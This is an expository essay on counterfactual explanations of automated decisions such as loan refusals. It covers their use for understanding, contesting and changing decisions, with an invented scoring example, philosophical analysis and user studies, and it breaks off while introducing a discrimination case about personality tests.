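# The three purposes of counterfactual explanation: understanding a decision, contesting it, and changing the next one

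## What a counterfactual explanation is and what it was proposed for

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for an automated decision about a person to come out otherwise. For example, a bank that has refused someone a loan might tell them the income at which its computer would have approved the application. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* for three purposes: to help people understand a decision, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what to change for a better result next time.

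The decisions discussed here are those that a computer program makes about people, wholly or in large part. The decision-maker is the bank, employer or authority that uses the program and is responsible for the outcome; the decision subject is the person the decision is about. Lending is the standard example. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reported a strong rise between 2023 and 2024 in European banks' uses of artificial intelligence, including credit scoring. After 13 workshops with banks, ECB Banking Supervision noted that humans still have a central place in credit scoring and that banks do not yet agree on what "explainability" means.

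Programmers used to write the rules of such systems by hand, which made results fairly easy to explain. In an old textbook example, a program recommends a tax cut because inflation is high and the country has a trade deficit. That rule gives two counterfactuals: the program would not have recommended the cut if inflation had been lower, or if there had been no deficit. A learned model has no such rule to read. It is trained on past cases, each with features (recorded facts, such as a borrower's income) and a known result, such as whether the borrower repaid. Training adjusts the model's weights, a large set of numbers, until its outputs match the known results as well as possible.

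A model's inner workings are hard to convey. Even Wachter and colleagues' small demonstration network had hundreds of weights, and the leading networks of the time chained together more than a thousand functions with over ten million parameters. They compare this with the seven or so items a person can hold in working memory. Decision-makers also have reasons to keep a model secret: trade secrets, the privacy of the people in the training data, and the worry that applicants will game a system they understand.

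### Facts outside the model

Counterfactual explanations were proposed as a way to explain a model's decision without explaining how the model works internally. In the original example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused the loan because their annual income was £30,000, and adds, "If your income had been £45,000 you would have been offered a loan." The general form is that the model returned score *p* because certain variables had the values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on. If those variables had instead had the values *v*₁′, *v*₂′ and so on, and all the others had stayed the same, the model would have returned *p*′.

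Wachter and colleagues contrasted counterfactual explanations with what researchers had usually meant by an explanation, which was an account of the model's internal state or logic. A counterfactual describes how the output depends on "external facts". The applicant learns that income mattered and what income would have sufficed, but nothing about the model's weights. Strictly speaking, these facts are the ones in the bank's records, so a counterfactual can be true of the model even if the income on file is wrong.

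Other researchers had tried to get around the difficulty by fitting a simple model, often a straight line, that mimics the complicated one near a single case. Wachter and colleagues likened this to pointing a driver north, which works for a short trip but can mislead on a long one because roads double back. To show the problem, they took a curve with a single input and drew straight-line approximations at one point on it, each fitted over a different range. Some of the lines rose and others fell. None of them helped a person who wanted a score of −10 or less, and one led to an input where the true score was 91.5. The counterfactual was 2.15, an input that does give the desired score. It conveys nothing else about the curve, and Wachter and colleagues granted that it would not help someone who wanted to know the slope.

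They took the underlying idea from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. The authors loosened this condition to say that a fact *q* explains a person's belief in *p* if the person would not have believed *p* had *q* been false. The model's score stands in for the belief, and the applicant's income for *q*. A fact can be false in endless ways, most of them far-fetched, so philosophers look to the "closest possible world", the situation that differs least from the actual one. On this view, the ideal explanation is the nearest counterfactual, which changes the recorded values as little as possible. The authors were not firmly committed to a single nearest counterfactual. They changed "closest possible world" in an early version of the abstract to "close possible world" in the published abstract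 of 2018, and they thought that several diverse counterfactuals would often help a person more than one.

### Finding a counterfactual

In training, the past cases stay fixed while the weights change. To find a counterfactual one does the opposite: hold the weights fixed, and change the input until the model gives the output that the person wanted. Write $x$ for the person's recorded features, $x'$ for the altered features, $f_w$ for the model with its weights $w$, and $y'$ for the wanted output. The search is then for

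$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The squared term measures how far the model's output at $x'$ is from the desired output. The distance $d(x, x')$ measures how far the altered features $x'$ are from the original features $x$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the squared term counts relative to the distance.

In practice, one fixes a value of $\lambda$, finds the best $x'$ for it, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to $y'$. When $\lambda$ is small, the best $x'$ stays near $x$ and misses the target. As $\lambda$ grows, the penalty for missing the target increases, so $x'$ has to move. The method that trains the model can also do this search, since both tasks involve following slopes downhill. The search can get stuck at a point that no small step improves, even though a better point lies elsewhere, so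 Wachter and colleagues ran it several times from random starting values and kept the best result. They suggested that the other end points could serve as additional counterfactuals.

Computer-vision researchers were already doing nearly the same calculation for a different reason. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that makes a classifier mislabel it, and often found changes too slight for a person to notice. The usual guess is that the altered pictures fall just outside the space of realistic ones. The paper warns that explanations can have the same problem, so $x'$ has to describe a possible case as well as a near one. An applicant aged 23 with 20 years in the same job might satisfy the formula, but no such person exists.

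The calculation also differs from the philosophical idea. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) point out in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* that the closest worlds include every case tied for the smallest distance. Popular methods return only one point, which doesn't guarantee the same outcome for nearby cases. If a model approves at an income of £45,000, it could still refuse at £46,000. Ignatiev and colleagues construct explanations that guarantee the changed outcome for more than a single instance.

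### Measuring the distance

Everything so far leaves open what "near" means. Income comes in thousands of pounds and age in tens of years, so adding up raw differences would make no sense. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing each feature's change by a measure of how much that feature varies from person to person, and then summing:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

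Here $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, which is the median gap between each person's value and the group's median. If five applicants earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £90,000, the median is £30,000, the gaps are £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £60,000, and the median gap is £10,000. A pay rise of £10,000 therefore counts as a distance of 1. If the highest earner made £900,000 instead, the median gap would be the same, but the standard deviation, the more usual measure of spread, would grow more than tenfold.

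The other reason for this formula is that it tends to change few features. Suppose an applicant is 2 points short, and changing feature A by one unit adds 1 point while changing feature B by one unit adds only 0.8. With plain sums, the smallest total is 2, from changing A alone, and shifting any of the change to B increases it. If each change is squared before adding, changing A alone gives a total of 4, while changing A by about 1.22 units and B by about 0.98 gives only 2.4, so the search changes both. Squaring favors spreading the change across features because a small first change to any feature adds almost nothing to the total. With a curved model, plain sums only tend to change few features, but they did so in the paper's demonstration on diabetes risk, where the model used eight medical features and each of the three printed explanations changed only one or two. The paper's reason for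 preferring a short list of changes is that it is easier to communicate and understand.

They called the formula a sensible first choice that others should refine for the subject and the task. *GradCFA* (2026), a method for neural networks, still uses the median absolute deviation and adds a separate penalty for the number of features changed. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes methods that minimise the set of changed features from methods that allow broad changes as long as the total shift is small. The systematic review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists at least half a dozen distances in use and notes that the choice among them significantly affects the results. "The nearest counterfactual" therefore always means the nearest under a chosen measure, and whoever chooses the measure influences which explanation the decision subject receives.

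### Three purposes and one kind of explanation

Wachter and colleagues asked what the subject of a decision might want an explanation for. They named three aims, without claiming that the list was complete. An explanation should "inform and help the individual understand why a particular decision was reached", provide grounds to contest the decision if the outcome is unwelcome, and show what would need to change for the person to get the desired result in future, "based on the current decision-making model".

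The three aims lead to different actions, and understanding may lead to none. Contesting a past decision means demanding that someone review or revoke it because it was wrong or improper, and the original proposal was especially concerned with decisions based on faulty data. A company may hold tens of thousands of entries about a person, who cannot check them all; a counterfactual about income shows that the income entry is worth checking. But accurate decisions can be unwelcome too, and a challenge may be hopeless or cost too much. The person may then prefer to change their own situation and apply again. The ability to get a better decision in this way is commonly called recourse.

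"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" argues that the European Union's data protection law offers little support for understanding a decision, contesting it or changing the next one. The paper states that "the content of an explanation must reflect its intended purpose," but it recommends one kind of explanation for all three purposes, the unconditional counterfactual explanation. People would receive it on request, whether the decision was favourable or unfavourable and whether or not a human had taken part. In the paper's conclusion, a single feature, income, serves all three purposes. The applicant learns that the bank refused them because their income was low, can contest the decision if the bank had their income wrong, and learns that another £4,000 a year would have brought approval.

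Income suits all three purposes unusually well because it affects the decision, a bank can get it wrong, and a person can sometimes raise it. Many features lack at least one of these properties. The authors partly recognized this problem. They noted that a single counterfactual might rest on data that is correct and that the person cannot change, which was one of their reasons for offering several. They left how many to offer, which ones, and the choice of distance measure to future research. They also acknowledged that counterfactuals may not be enough where people need to know how a system works as a whole, and that they do not provide the statistics needed to test a system for racial bias.

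However, the formula does not take the explanation's purpose as an input. For a given model, person and distance measure, it returns the same counterfactual whether the applicant suspects a mistake or plans to reapply.

### A loan with four ways to approval

An invented case illustrates the difficulty. A bank scores loan applications by adding up points: 2 for every £10,000 of income, 1 for every year in the current job, and 2 if the applicant is 25 or over. It subtracts 3 points for each recorded default (failure to repay an earlier debt). Approval requires 6 points. A 23-year-old applicant has an income of £30,000, one year in the current job, and one recorded default. The score is 4, so the bank refuses the loan.

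| Recorded features | Income | Default | Years in job | Age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they stand | 6 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Income of £40,000 | 8 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| No default | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Three years in the job | 6 | −3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Aged 25 | 6 | −3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Any one of the four changes brings approval, and so do some combinations, such as an income of £35,000 with two years in the job. The bank could truthfully offer any of these as a counterfactual explanation, so one decision has many true counterfactuals, even under a rule simple enough to work out on paper.

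Distance alone does not determine which counterfactual to give, because it depends on the bank's other customers. Suppose that across those customers the median absolute deviation is £10,000 for income, four years for time in the job and ten years for age. The income change then has a distance of 1, the change in job tenure 0.5 and the change in age 0.2, so being 25 is the nearest of the three. At a bank whose customers are nearly all in their twenties, the median absolute deviation might be one year for both age and job tenure, and still £10,000 for income. The changes in age and tenure would then each have a distance of 2, and the higher income would be nearest, although the applicant and the scoring rule are the same. The formula does not work for the default if more than half of the customers have none, because the median absolute deviation is then zero and someone has to choose another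 scale by hand.

The applicant never defaulted. The bank recorded the default by mistake, and nothing in the model's input shows the error. All four counterfactuals are still true of the model. Which of them should the bank tell the applicant?

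## Understanding: when a counterfactual explains a decision

Suppose the applicant only wants to know why the bank refused, and does not plan to complain or apply again. All four counterfactuals are true, so we need another way to tell which of them explains the refusal. One test is the condition that Wachter and colleagues adapted from the theory of knowledge: "If q were false, S would not believe p." Here *S* is the model and *p* is "this person should not get a loan". If *q* is the default, the condition holds, because without the default the score would be 7.

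The condition needs more care with quantities. If *q* is "the income is £30,000", the closest situation in which *q* is false is an income a pound higher or lower, and the model would still refuse. The condition works if *q* is "the income is below £40,000". The bank therefore has to find the model's threshold before it can state the fact that explains the refusal, and the search for a counterfactual finds it. With *q* in this form, income, time in the job and age all meet the condition.

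The condition concerns what *S* believes, even if the belief is badly founded. In the paper's example, someone thinks a person is trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust without justifying it. Likewise, if a model refused people for something that had no bearing on whether they repay, a counterfactual that revealed this would explain the decision well, even though the decision was bad. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, complain that researchers in explainable AI (XAI) often confuse explaining with justifying, and give good reasons for an output instead of the actual ones.

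The word "believe" is only an analogy here. On one view, giving someone's reasons for a decision means showing why it seemed good from their standpoint, which assumes that they have recognisable concerns and beliefs. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* argues that opaque models do not meet this condition. It recommends treating explanations of their outputs as causal, because users who expect reasons may rely on them too much.

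### Refused rather than what?

Every event has many causes, but explanations usually cite only a few. A fire needs oxygen as well as a spark, yet people normally explain it by the spark alone. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, traced this choice to the question people have in mind. They often ask "Why this rather than that?", and which cause is relevant depends on the "that", which philosophers call the foil. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than last year. It does not explain why India has a famine when another country with the same drought has none, though a failure to store food might. Lipton's rule was to look for a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the foil.

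The rule works well on the loan. Suppose the applicant has a colleague with the same age, income and time in the job but no default on record, who scores 7 and gets a loan. If the applicant asks why the bank refused them and not the colleague, the only possible answer is the default. If they ask the same question about a friend who is 26 but has an otherwise identical record, including the default, and who scores 6 and gets a loan, the answer is age.

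Having many true counterfactuals is less of a problem when a person can say which comparison puzzles them. But an applicant who asks only "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" still gets four answers. Lipton's list of questions that his account left open includes cases with several differences.

He also thought that we usually compare a person with other people because we can't make the comparison we really want. To find out why Smith fell ill, we would ideally compare him with himself as he would have been without the illness. Since that is impossible, we compare him with Jones. A computer model allows something very close to the ideal comparison, because the bank can change one entry in the same application and run the model again. This seems the best philosophical argument for counterfactual explanations, but it applies only if the bank reruns the model that made the decision,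 on the data it held at the time. If the bank has retrained the model since, a counterfactual from the new version may be true and still not explain the old refusal.

### Causes that the nearest counterfactual leaves out

The philosopher James Woodward defined X as a cause of Y, roughly, if some possible change to X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, applied this definition to counterfactual explanations, where the causes in question are causes of the model's output. Causal inference is the field that estimates effects in the world, such as whether staying in a job raises a person's income. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, point out that researchers in both fields ask what would have happened in different circumstances, but use and interpret the answers differently.

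By Woodward's test, a true counterfactual that changes a single feature always identifies a cause of the output, but it may not identify every cause. A feature passes the test if some possible change to it, however large, would alter the output, whereas a search for the nearest counterfactual keeps only the smallest such change. At the first of the two banks imagined earlier, turning 25 was a smaller change than a higher income or a longer time in the job, so that bank would report only age.

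The applicant would then know one cause of the refusal, which Baron calls partial causal understanding. Full understanding means identifying every cause and mistaking nothing else for one. The applicant could still draw a false conclusion from a true counterfactual, such as that the bank refused them for their age and that the default did no harm.

Baron also separates understanding from the feeling of having understood. People can find an explanation satisfying because it is familiar or suggests a plan, and still be wrong about the causes. To produce understanding, a counterfactual must be true of the model as it was when it made the decision, convey the factors that mattered and not just a similar case with a different outcome, and leave the recipient with correct beliefs about those factors.

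### What the applicant will infer

A single counterfactual leaves a lot for the reader to infer. In *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, Buijsman (2022) compares two answers to why a baseball broke a window. One is that the window would have survived a slower ball, and the other is that it would have survived if the Earth had had a certain greater mass. Both can be true, since with enough extra gravity the ball would have hit the ground first. But the answer about the Earth is baffling until someone supplies the physics, while the answer about speed makes sense immediately because it suggests a rule that glass breaks when a ball hits it above a certain speed. Buijsman concludes that a counterfactual explains only when it suggests a reasonable generalisation.

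This follows Woodward's account of explanation, which requires both the actual value of the cause X and a generalisation that relates changes in X to changes in the effect Y. The generalisation must be at least approximately true, fit what happened, and be right about at least one case in which Y would have been different. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) similarly argues that a satisfactory explanation consists of counterfactual cases and a causal equation that supports them.

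An applicant who hears that £40,000 would have been enough will probably infer, wrongly, that this bank requires £40,000 from everyone. A 23-year-old with one year in the job and no default gets a loan at £25,000. The correct generalisation is the scoring rule itself, which fits in a sentence because it was invented to be simple. Trained models rarely have a rule this short, and simple stand-ins can mislead badly, as Wachter and colleagues showed with linear approximations. Freiesleben and König think counterfactuals may also be the wrong tool for understanding a model, since they give "extremely limited insight" into it.

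The bank could tell the applicant more than a single counterfactual does without revealing the model's weights. It could say, "We approve applicants of your age with one default and one year in their job if they earn £40,000 or more." This is still about one person's case, but it answers what-if questions about a whole range of incomes and shows the applicant that the £40,000 figure depends on the rest of the record. To say it truthfully, the bank must check that approval holds at every higher income, which a single point from a search does not establish.

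Barely visible changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it. Each such change gives a counterfactual that is true of the model and very close to the original picture, and by Woodward's test the altered pixels are causes of the label. But a person who sees two apparently identical pictures with different labels learns nothing about why the first got its label, because the pair suggests no generalisation.

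The usual remedy is to accept only realistic inputs. Without this limit, a search can return impossible values even on simple data. Wachter and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that predicts law students' first-year marks from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With an unsuitable distance measure, the search changed one student's grade average from 3.7 to −1.6 to reach an average predicted mark. Freiesleben and König argue that such answers are worthless to most people because models that fit the same data equally well give different predictions for cases unlike any in that data. They allow that an engineer debugging a model may want to test it on such cases.

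Even a realistic counterfactual can fail to explain a decision. In an example Buijsman cites, a classifier labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as "banana". It labelled the same picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue. This counterfactual is near, true and entirely realistic, but it still puzzles anyone who does not already suspect that the classifier relies too much on yellow. Two or three more examples with yellow objects would probably help more than a nearer counterfactual.

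### When no single change is enough

Suppose a bank refuses anyone who earns less than £20,000 and anyone with a default. An applicant earns £15,000 and has a default. Removing the default or raising the income alone would not change the decision, because the other rule would still apply. Neither fact on its own meets the condition "If q were false, S would not believe p", although either was enough for a refusal.

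Wachter and colleagues' general form lets several variables change together, so it avoids the absurd conclusion that nothing explains this refusal. The bank can say that it would have approved the loan if the income had been £20,000 and there had been no default. Baron similarly counts a feature as part of a cause if changing it flips the output in combination with other changes but not alone. This definition is too broad. If a higher income alone flips the output, then a higher income and a different star sign flip it too, and the star sign would count as part of a cause. The definition must also require that no smaller group of the same changes would flip the output.

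Even with that repair, the joint counterfactual doesn't show whether a high enough income would make up for the default. It would at a bank that adds up points but not at a bank with strict rules, and both banks could truthfully give the same counterfactual to an applicant who is short on two counts. People who want to know why they were refused would surely want to know which kind of bank they are dealing with, and they can't learn that from one counterfactual.

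Baron's answer is to work out every cause and part of a cause and put them in a searchable list. The number of combinations makes this hard. A model with 20 features has more than a million groups of features to check, each with many possible values, and Baron grants that someone would still have to show that the computation is feasible.

### Necessary and sufficient reasons

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* gives a more exact account of what different counterfactuals convey. It proves which of nine properties one might want from a method can hold together, and from this derives five types of counterfactual, which take two forms. A necessary reason is a part of the actual case without which the decision would have been different, while a sufficient reason is something absent from the case that would have changed the decision if it had been present.

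The forms can give different results when applied. Suppose the bank with the points system records only whether an applicant has ever defaulted, so the deduction is never more than 3 points. The applicant's default is then a necessary reason for the refusal, because the only alternative is "no default", which brings approval. The income of £30,000 is not a necessary reason, because £20,000 is also an alternative and would not help. The same goes for the age of 23 and the one year in the job. These results depend on how the bank keeps its records. If it recorded only whether applicants are under 25, rather than their exact age, age would also be a necessary reason.

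An income of £40,000 is a sufficient reason, but only for this applicant. Someone of the same age who also has a default and has just started a job would score 5 with that income and be refused. An income of £45,000 is enough for any applicant, because it adds 9 points, a default takes off at most 3, and no other feature can lower the score. The paper calls a reason like the £45,000 income "sceptical", because it reverses the decision whatever the rest of the record looks like, and one like the £40,000 income "credulous", because it reverses the decision in one particular case.

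Nearly all existing methods, including every one that uses a distance measure to pick the nearest case, produce credulous sufficient reasons about individual decisions. This is excusable because the paper proves that stronger guarantees are not always possible. No method can always return an answer, mention only values that the person does not already have, and guarantee that those values would reverse the decision for anyone. Necessary reasons may not exist either. For example, the applicant with a default and £15,000 has none at the bank with strict rules if that bank records income as an amount.

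Where necessary reasons exist, the paper describes them as better suited to people. One short statement covers every alternative value, and cognitive science research finds that people generally prefer short explanations. A necessary reason also helps understanding because it is about the applicant's actual record. "You have a default" comes closer to answering "Why did you refuse me?" than "£40,000 would have been enough" does. But it leaves out the other routes to approval, which the scoring rule equally allows.

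### The principal reasons in American credit notices

American lenders have long had to tell applicants the "principal reasons" for refusing them credit. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) compares these reasons with counterfactuals. Both select a few features from many and keep the rest of the model hidden, but they choose those features differently.

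The regulation does not define a principal reason precisely, but its official commentary suggests two ways to find one. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who only just passed. Neither method involves looking for the change that would reverse the decision. Barocas and colleagues add that it is unclear whether lenders use these methods.

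Both can easily be applied to the loan. Suppose all applicants average £45,000 and five years in the job, and all are over 25. Those who only just passed average £25,000 and one year in the job, and half of them are 25 or over. Nobody in either group has a default.

| | The applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
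| Income | 6 | 9 | 3 | 5 | −1 |
| Default | −3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Years in job | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Age | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The principal reason changes with the comparison group, even though the applicant and the scoring rule stay the same. It is time in the job, where the applicant loses 4 points, when the comparison is with all applicants, and the default when the comparison is with those who just passed. The nearest counterfactual, under the distances used above, was a change in age, which has the smallest shortfall in the comparison with all applicants.

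In Lipton's terms, a counterfactual and a principal reason have different foils. A counterfactual compares the applicant with a version of themselves who was approved. A principal reason compares them with other people, so it can change when the other applicants change, even if the model does not. It may also cite a feature that is slow to change, such as time in the job. Two more years in the job would be enough for approval, but an applicant who could raise their income by £10,000 next month would qualify much sooner.

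Barocas and colleagues nevertheless see a case for principal reasons. Looking for the largest shortfalls identifies the serious deficiencies that counted against an applicant, while looking for the nearest change identifies near misses. An applicant who gets useful advice about a near miss might never learn what counted most against them. They describe the principal reason as closer to a justification of the decision, and the counterfactual as guidance for the future. A notice may also list several reasons, usually up to four, so it could mention both the low income and the default at the bank where either alone was enough.

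However, the notices are vague. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short, or by how much. To help applicants understand the decision, the best notice would probably combine the two approaches by listing the features that lost the applicant the most points and, for each one, the value at which the decision would have changed, if there is one.

### What people learn from counterfactuals

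Few researchers have checked whether people who read counterfactuals understand the model any better. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation, only 21% of which included any test with users.

In their own experiment, 127 participants judged whether people were over the alcohol limit for driving. A simulated app called SafeLimit gave the official answer from five features: units drunk, body weight, time spent drinking, gender, and whether the stomach was full. In the training phase, each participant judged 40 cases and saw the app's answer after each. A group of 41 also read a counterfactual, for instance that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. Another 43 read a causal sentence, for instance that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The remaining 43 saw only the answer.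 Everyone then judged 40 new cases without answers or explanations. Half of the cases were over the limit, so guessing would get about half right.

| Group | Correct judgements, both phases | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.83 | 26.15 |
| Causal sentence | 61.4% | 22.79 | 20.21 |
| Result only | 59.0% | 25.86 | 23.12 |

The counterfactual group scored 4.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only results. That difference is unlikely to be chance, but it amounts to only about two cases in forty. The difference in scores between counterfactuals and causal sentences could easily be chance. Yet people were clearly more satisfied with the counterfactuals than with the causal sentences, and trusted the app more after reading them. Much of the advantage of counterfactuals over causal sentences therefore seems to be in how people feel about them.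 The comparison also favors counterfactuals, because the causal sentence only repeated a value that participants could already see, while the counterfactual added a value on the other side of the threshold.

The kind of feature mattered more than the kind of explanation. Participants did best on gender and on whether the stomach was full, which each have two possible values, and they improved between the phases on both. They did not improve on units, weight or time, whichever explanation they had read. If this carries over to lending, applicants will learn more from a counterfactual about a yes-or-no feature, such as a past default, than from one about income, which is the standard example.

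*How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems*, a talk at IPMU 2024, also reported that people's preference for counterfactuals does not fully match how accurately they predict an AI system's decisions. Buijsman describes an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021) with a simulated app that advised on insulin doses. Participants who saw two contrasting cases for each decision were no better than those who saw no explanation at naming the decisive factor or predicting the advice. Participants who read a rule, such as that one drink or less would have meant a normal dose, were better at naming the factor but not at predicting the advice. Warren and colleagues add that participants tended to follow the app even when it was wrong.

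Buijsman takes these results as support for giving people generalisations. They offer some support, but the rules in the insulin experiment were themselves counterfactuals, with a range instead of a single value, and they still did not help people predict. Buijsman and the experimenters think the rules failed because each covered only one decision. People do try to generalise from separate cases, but a study by Chromik and colleagues, which Buijsman also cites, found that they usually get it wrong.

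In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested which kind of counterfactual teaches people more. Players in a game fed imaginary creatures, so they couldn't rely on prior knowledge, and had to work out which diet made the creatures thrive. Some players received the closest counterfactual to their last choice. Others received one that the computer also rated as plausible, meaning typical of the data behind the model. The players who received the closest counterfactuals learned more, but a survey afterwards found no difference in how the two groups rated the experience.

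That favours nearness, but in psychological work by Delaney and colleagues (2022), cited by Baron, people leaned towards typical cases over minimal changes. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. A player who gets many rounds of feedback can use close counterfactuals to find where the decision changes. A loan applicant gets only one letter, and we can't tell from a feeding game whether a close counterfactual would work better than a typical one in that situation.

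### When a language model explains itself

In all these cases, somebody computes the counterfactual by running the model on altered inputs, or knows the formula. A bank that uses a language model to assess an application could instead ask the model what would have changed its answer. The reply would be fluent, but it is new text, and nothing guarantees that it matches what the model would do with the altered application.

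In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne and colleagues (2025) tested whether the counterfactuals that models give for their own answers are valid and minimal. A counterfactual is valid if the model changes its answer when given the altered case, and minimal if it alters no more than necessary. When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave valid ones that were far from minimal. When asked for the smallest change, they usually made changes too small to alter the answer. The pattern held across several models and datasets.

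In the loan example, the first failure would be like telling the applicant that £90,000 would have been enough, which is true but gives them almost no idea where the threshold is. The second would be like telling them that £31,000 would have been enough, which looks precise but is false. The false answer is worse for understanding, and the applicant has no way to spot it.

Newer models may do better, but fluent explanations are not evidence that they do. The bank can test these counterfactuals like any others, by putting the altered application back into the model that made the decision, without the earlier conversation, and checking whether the decision changes. Because a language model can give different answers to the same question, the bank would have to run both the original and the altered application several times. If the model sometimes approves the original, no feature in it fully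 explains the refusal.

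## Grounds to contest: what a counterfactual can reveal

The loan applicant may understand the refusal and still think the bank got it wrong. In this case they are right, since they never defaulted. To get the refusal withdrawn, they have to find the error and convince the bank of it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, examine how far counterfactual explanations help with this. They define contestability as providing information that gives a decision subject "a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked."

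Huang and Grote have a layperson in mind, though experts may help. "Revoked" also covers milder remedies, such as correcting the record or running the application again. They speak of information rather than explanation because other facts can help too. For example, if the model was very unsure about the applicant, that is a reason to review the refusal, even though it doesn't explain it. For simplicity, they consider only fully automated decisions. When an official decides with a model's advice, the person also has to find out what the official did with that advice, since people can misuse a good prediction or correct for a bad one.

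Contestation is backward-looking because it aims to change a past decision, while recourse aims to change a future one. Huang and Grote also call it adversarial. The person assumes the decision is mistaken or improper, and the decision-maker may not want them to prove it, because admitting an error can damage trust and lead to legal claims. Someone who asks for recourse accepts the decision and wants advice, which a decision-maker such as a bank has less reason to withhold.

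Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to get a decision reviewed (the review standard, which they call "triggering") from evidence strong enough to reverse it (the overturn standard). Their definition requires the information to meet only the review standard, which means showing a serious possibility of error. What counts as serious depends on the law and practice of the field. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it would have approved the loan without the default, and the applicant replies that they never defaulted. That should be enough for a review, but not to reverse the refusal, because the bank has only the applicant's word. A letter from the earlier lender confirming that the debt was someone else's would probably be enough to reverse it.

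Huang and Grote use "justification" for the separate question of whether a bank should use the model at all. Justification concerns the model's reliability and fairness across everyone it will be used on, and the developers and the decision-maker bear the burden of proof. A person contesting a decision has to find what went wrong in that particular decision. A model that is right about 95 applicants in 100 may be well justified and still be wrong about this one.

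### Wider accounts of contestability

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) uses "contestable" more broadly, to describe a system in which people can intervene throughout its life, including during development. It draws five features of such systems and six development practices from a review of the literature. Explanations are one of the features. The others are built-in safeguards, controls that let people correct a decision, a way to request human review, and tools for outside scrutiny. One possible safeguard is a second automated system that checks the first one's decisions and passes any disagreement to a person.

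*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government, which had proposed contestability as one of eight ethical principles for AI. The contributors, who included companies, academics and community groups, disagreed about whether contestability matters for its own sake or only as a means to fairness and accountability, but most wanted the same review procedures that already exist for human decisions. People need to know that a decision has been made about them and that they can contest it. They then need an explanation, a clear way to request a review, and the review itself.

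An explanation is of little use if the other steps needed to contest a decision are missing. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a moderation decision. Platforms often gave them no instructions for starting an appeal, and some platforms had no review process at all.

Huang and Grote prefer their narrow definition because the information that justifies using a model on a population may not help one person dispute a decision. The narrow definition is also better for judging explanations, since it's easier to check whether a letter gave someone grounds for a complaint than whether a whole system is open to challenge. But a letter that gives someone grounds for a complaint won't help them contest the decision if nobody will look at the complaint.

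*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) bases decision-makers' duty to supply grounds for complaints against themselves on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", which is the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution's rules. Self-advocacy has a forward-looking part, such as gaining the qualifications that a job requires, and a backward-looking part, such as getting a mistake corrected. Vredenburgh argues that planning depends on correction, because it only makes sense to work towards a goal for years if one can reliably put mistakes right along the way. The interest matters most in institutions that have power over people and that people can't reasonably avoid.

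Vredenburgh also argues that evidence of a problem is often not enough without the reasons behind the rule. Some employers, for example, use credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness. An applicant who learns that they were rejected because of their credit score is unlikely to know that the employer was using it to judge trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor measure of it. She therefore wants decision-makers to state their general rules and the reasons for them, and people to have free help from experts and caseworkers. This is a serious objection to relying on counterfactuals alone, because "You would have got the job with a better credit score" doesn't explain why the employer considered the score relevant, and that reason may be the weakest part of the employer's case.

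Critics doubt that such a right is workable. Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* that the explanations people have moral reasons to want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Counterfactuals seem to avoid some of these objections because they take little computation and are easy to read. Huang and Grote test this on three common grounds for contesting a decision: discrimination, a pattern that does not fit the individual, and wrong data.

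### Discrimination and the case of Kyle Behm

In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs, and every employer rejected him. All the applications included a personality test. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Doctors had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier, but he had received no negative feedback on his behaviour at work since. His father, a lawyer, filed discrimination charges with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. According to ABA Journal's *Do job personality tests discriminate?*, the commission added the complaints against two of the companies, Kroger and PetSmart, to an existing investigation.

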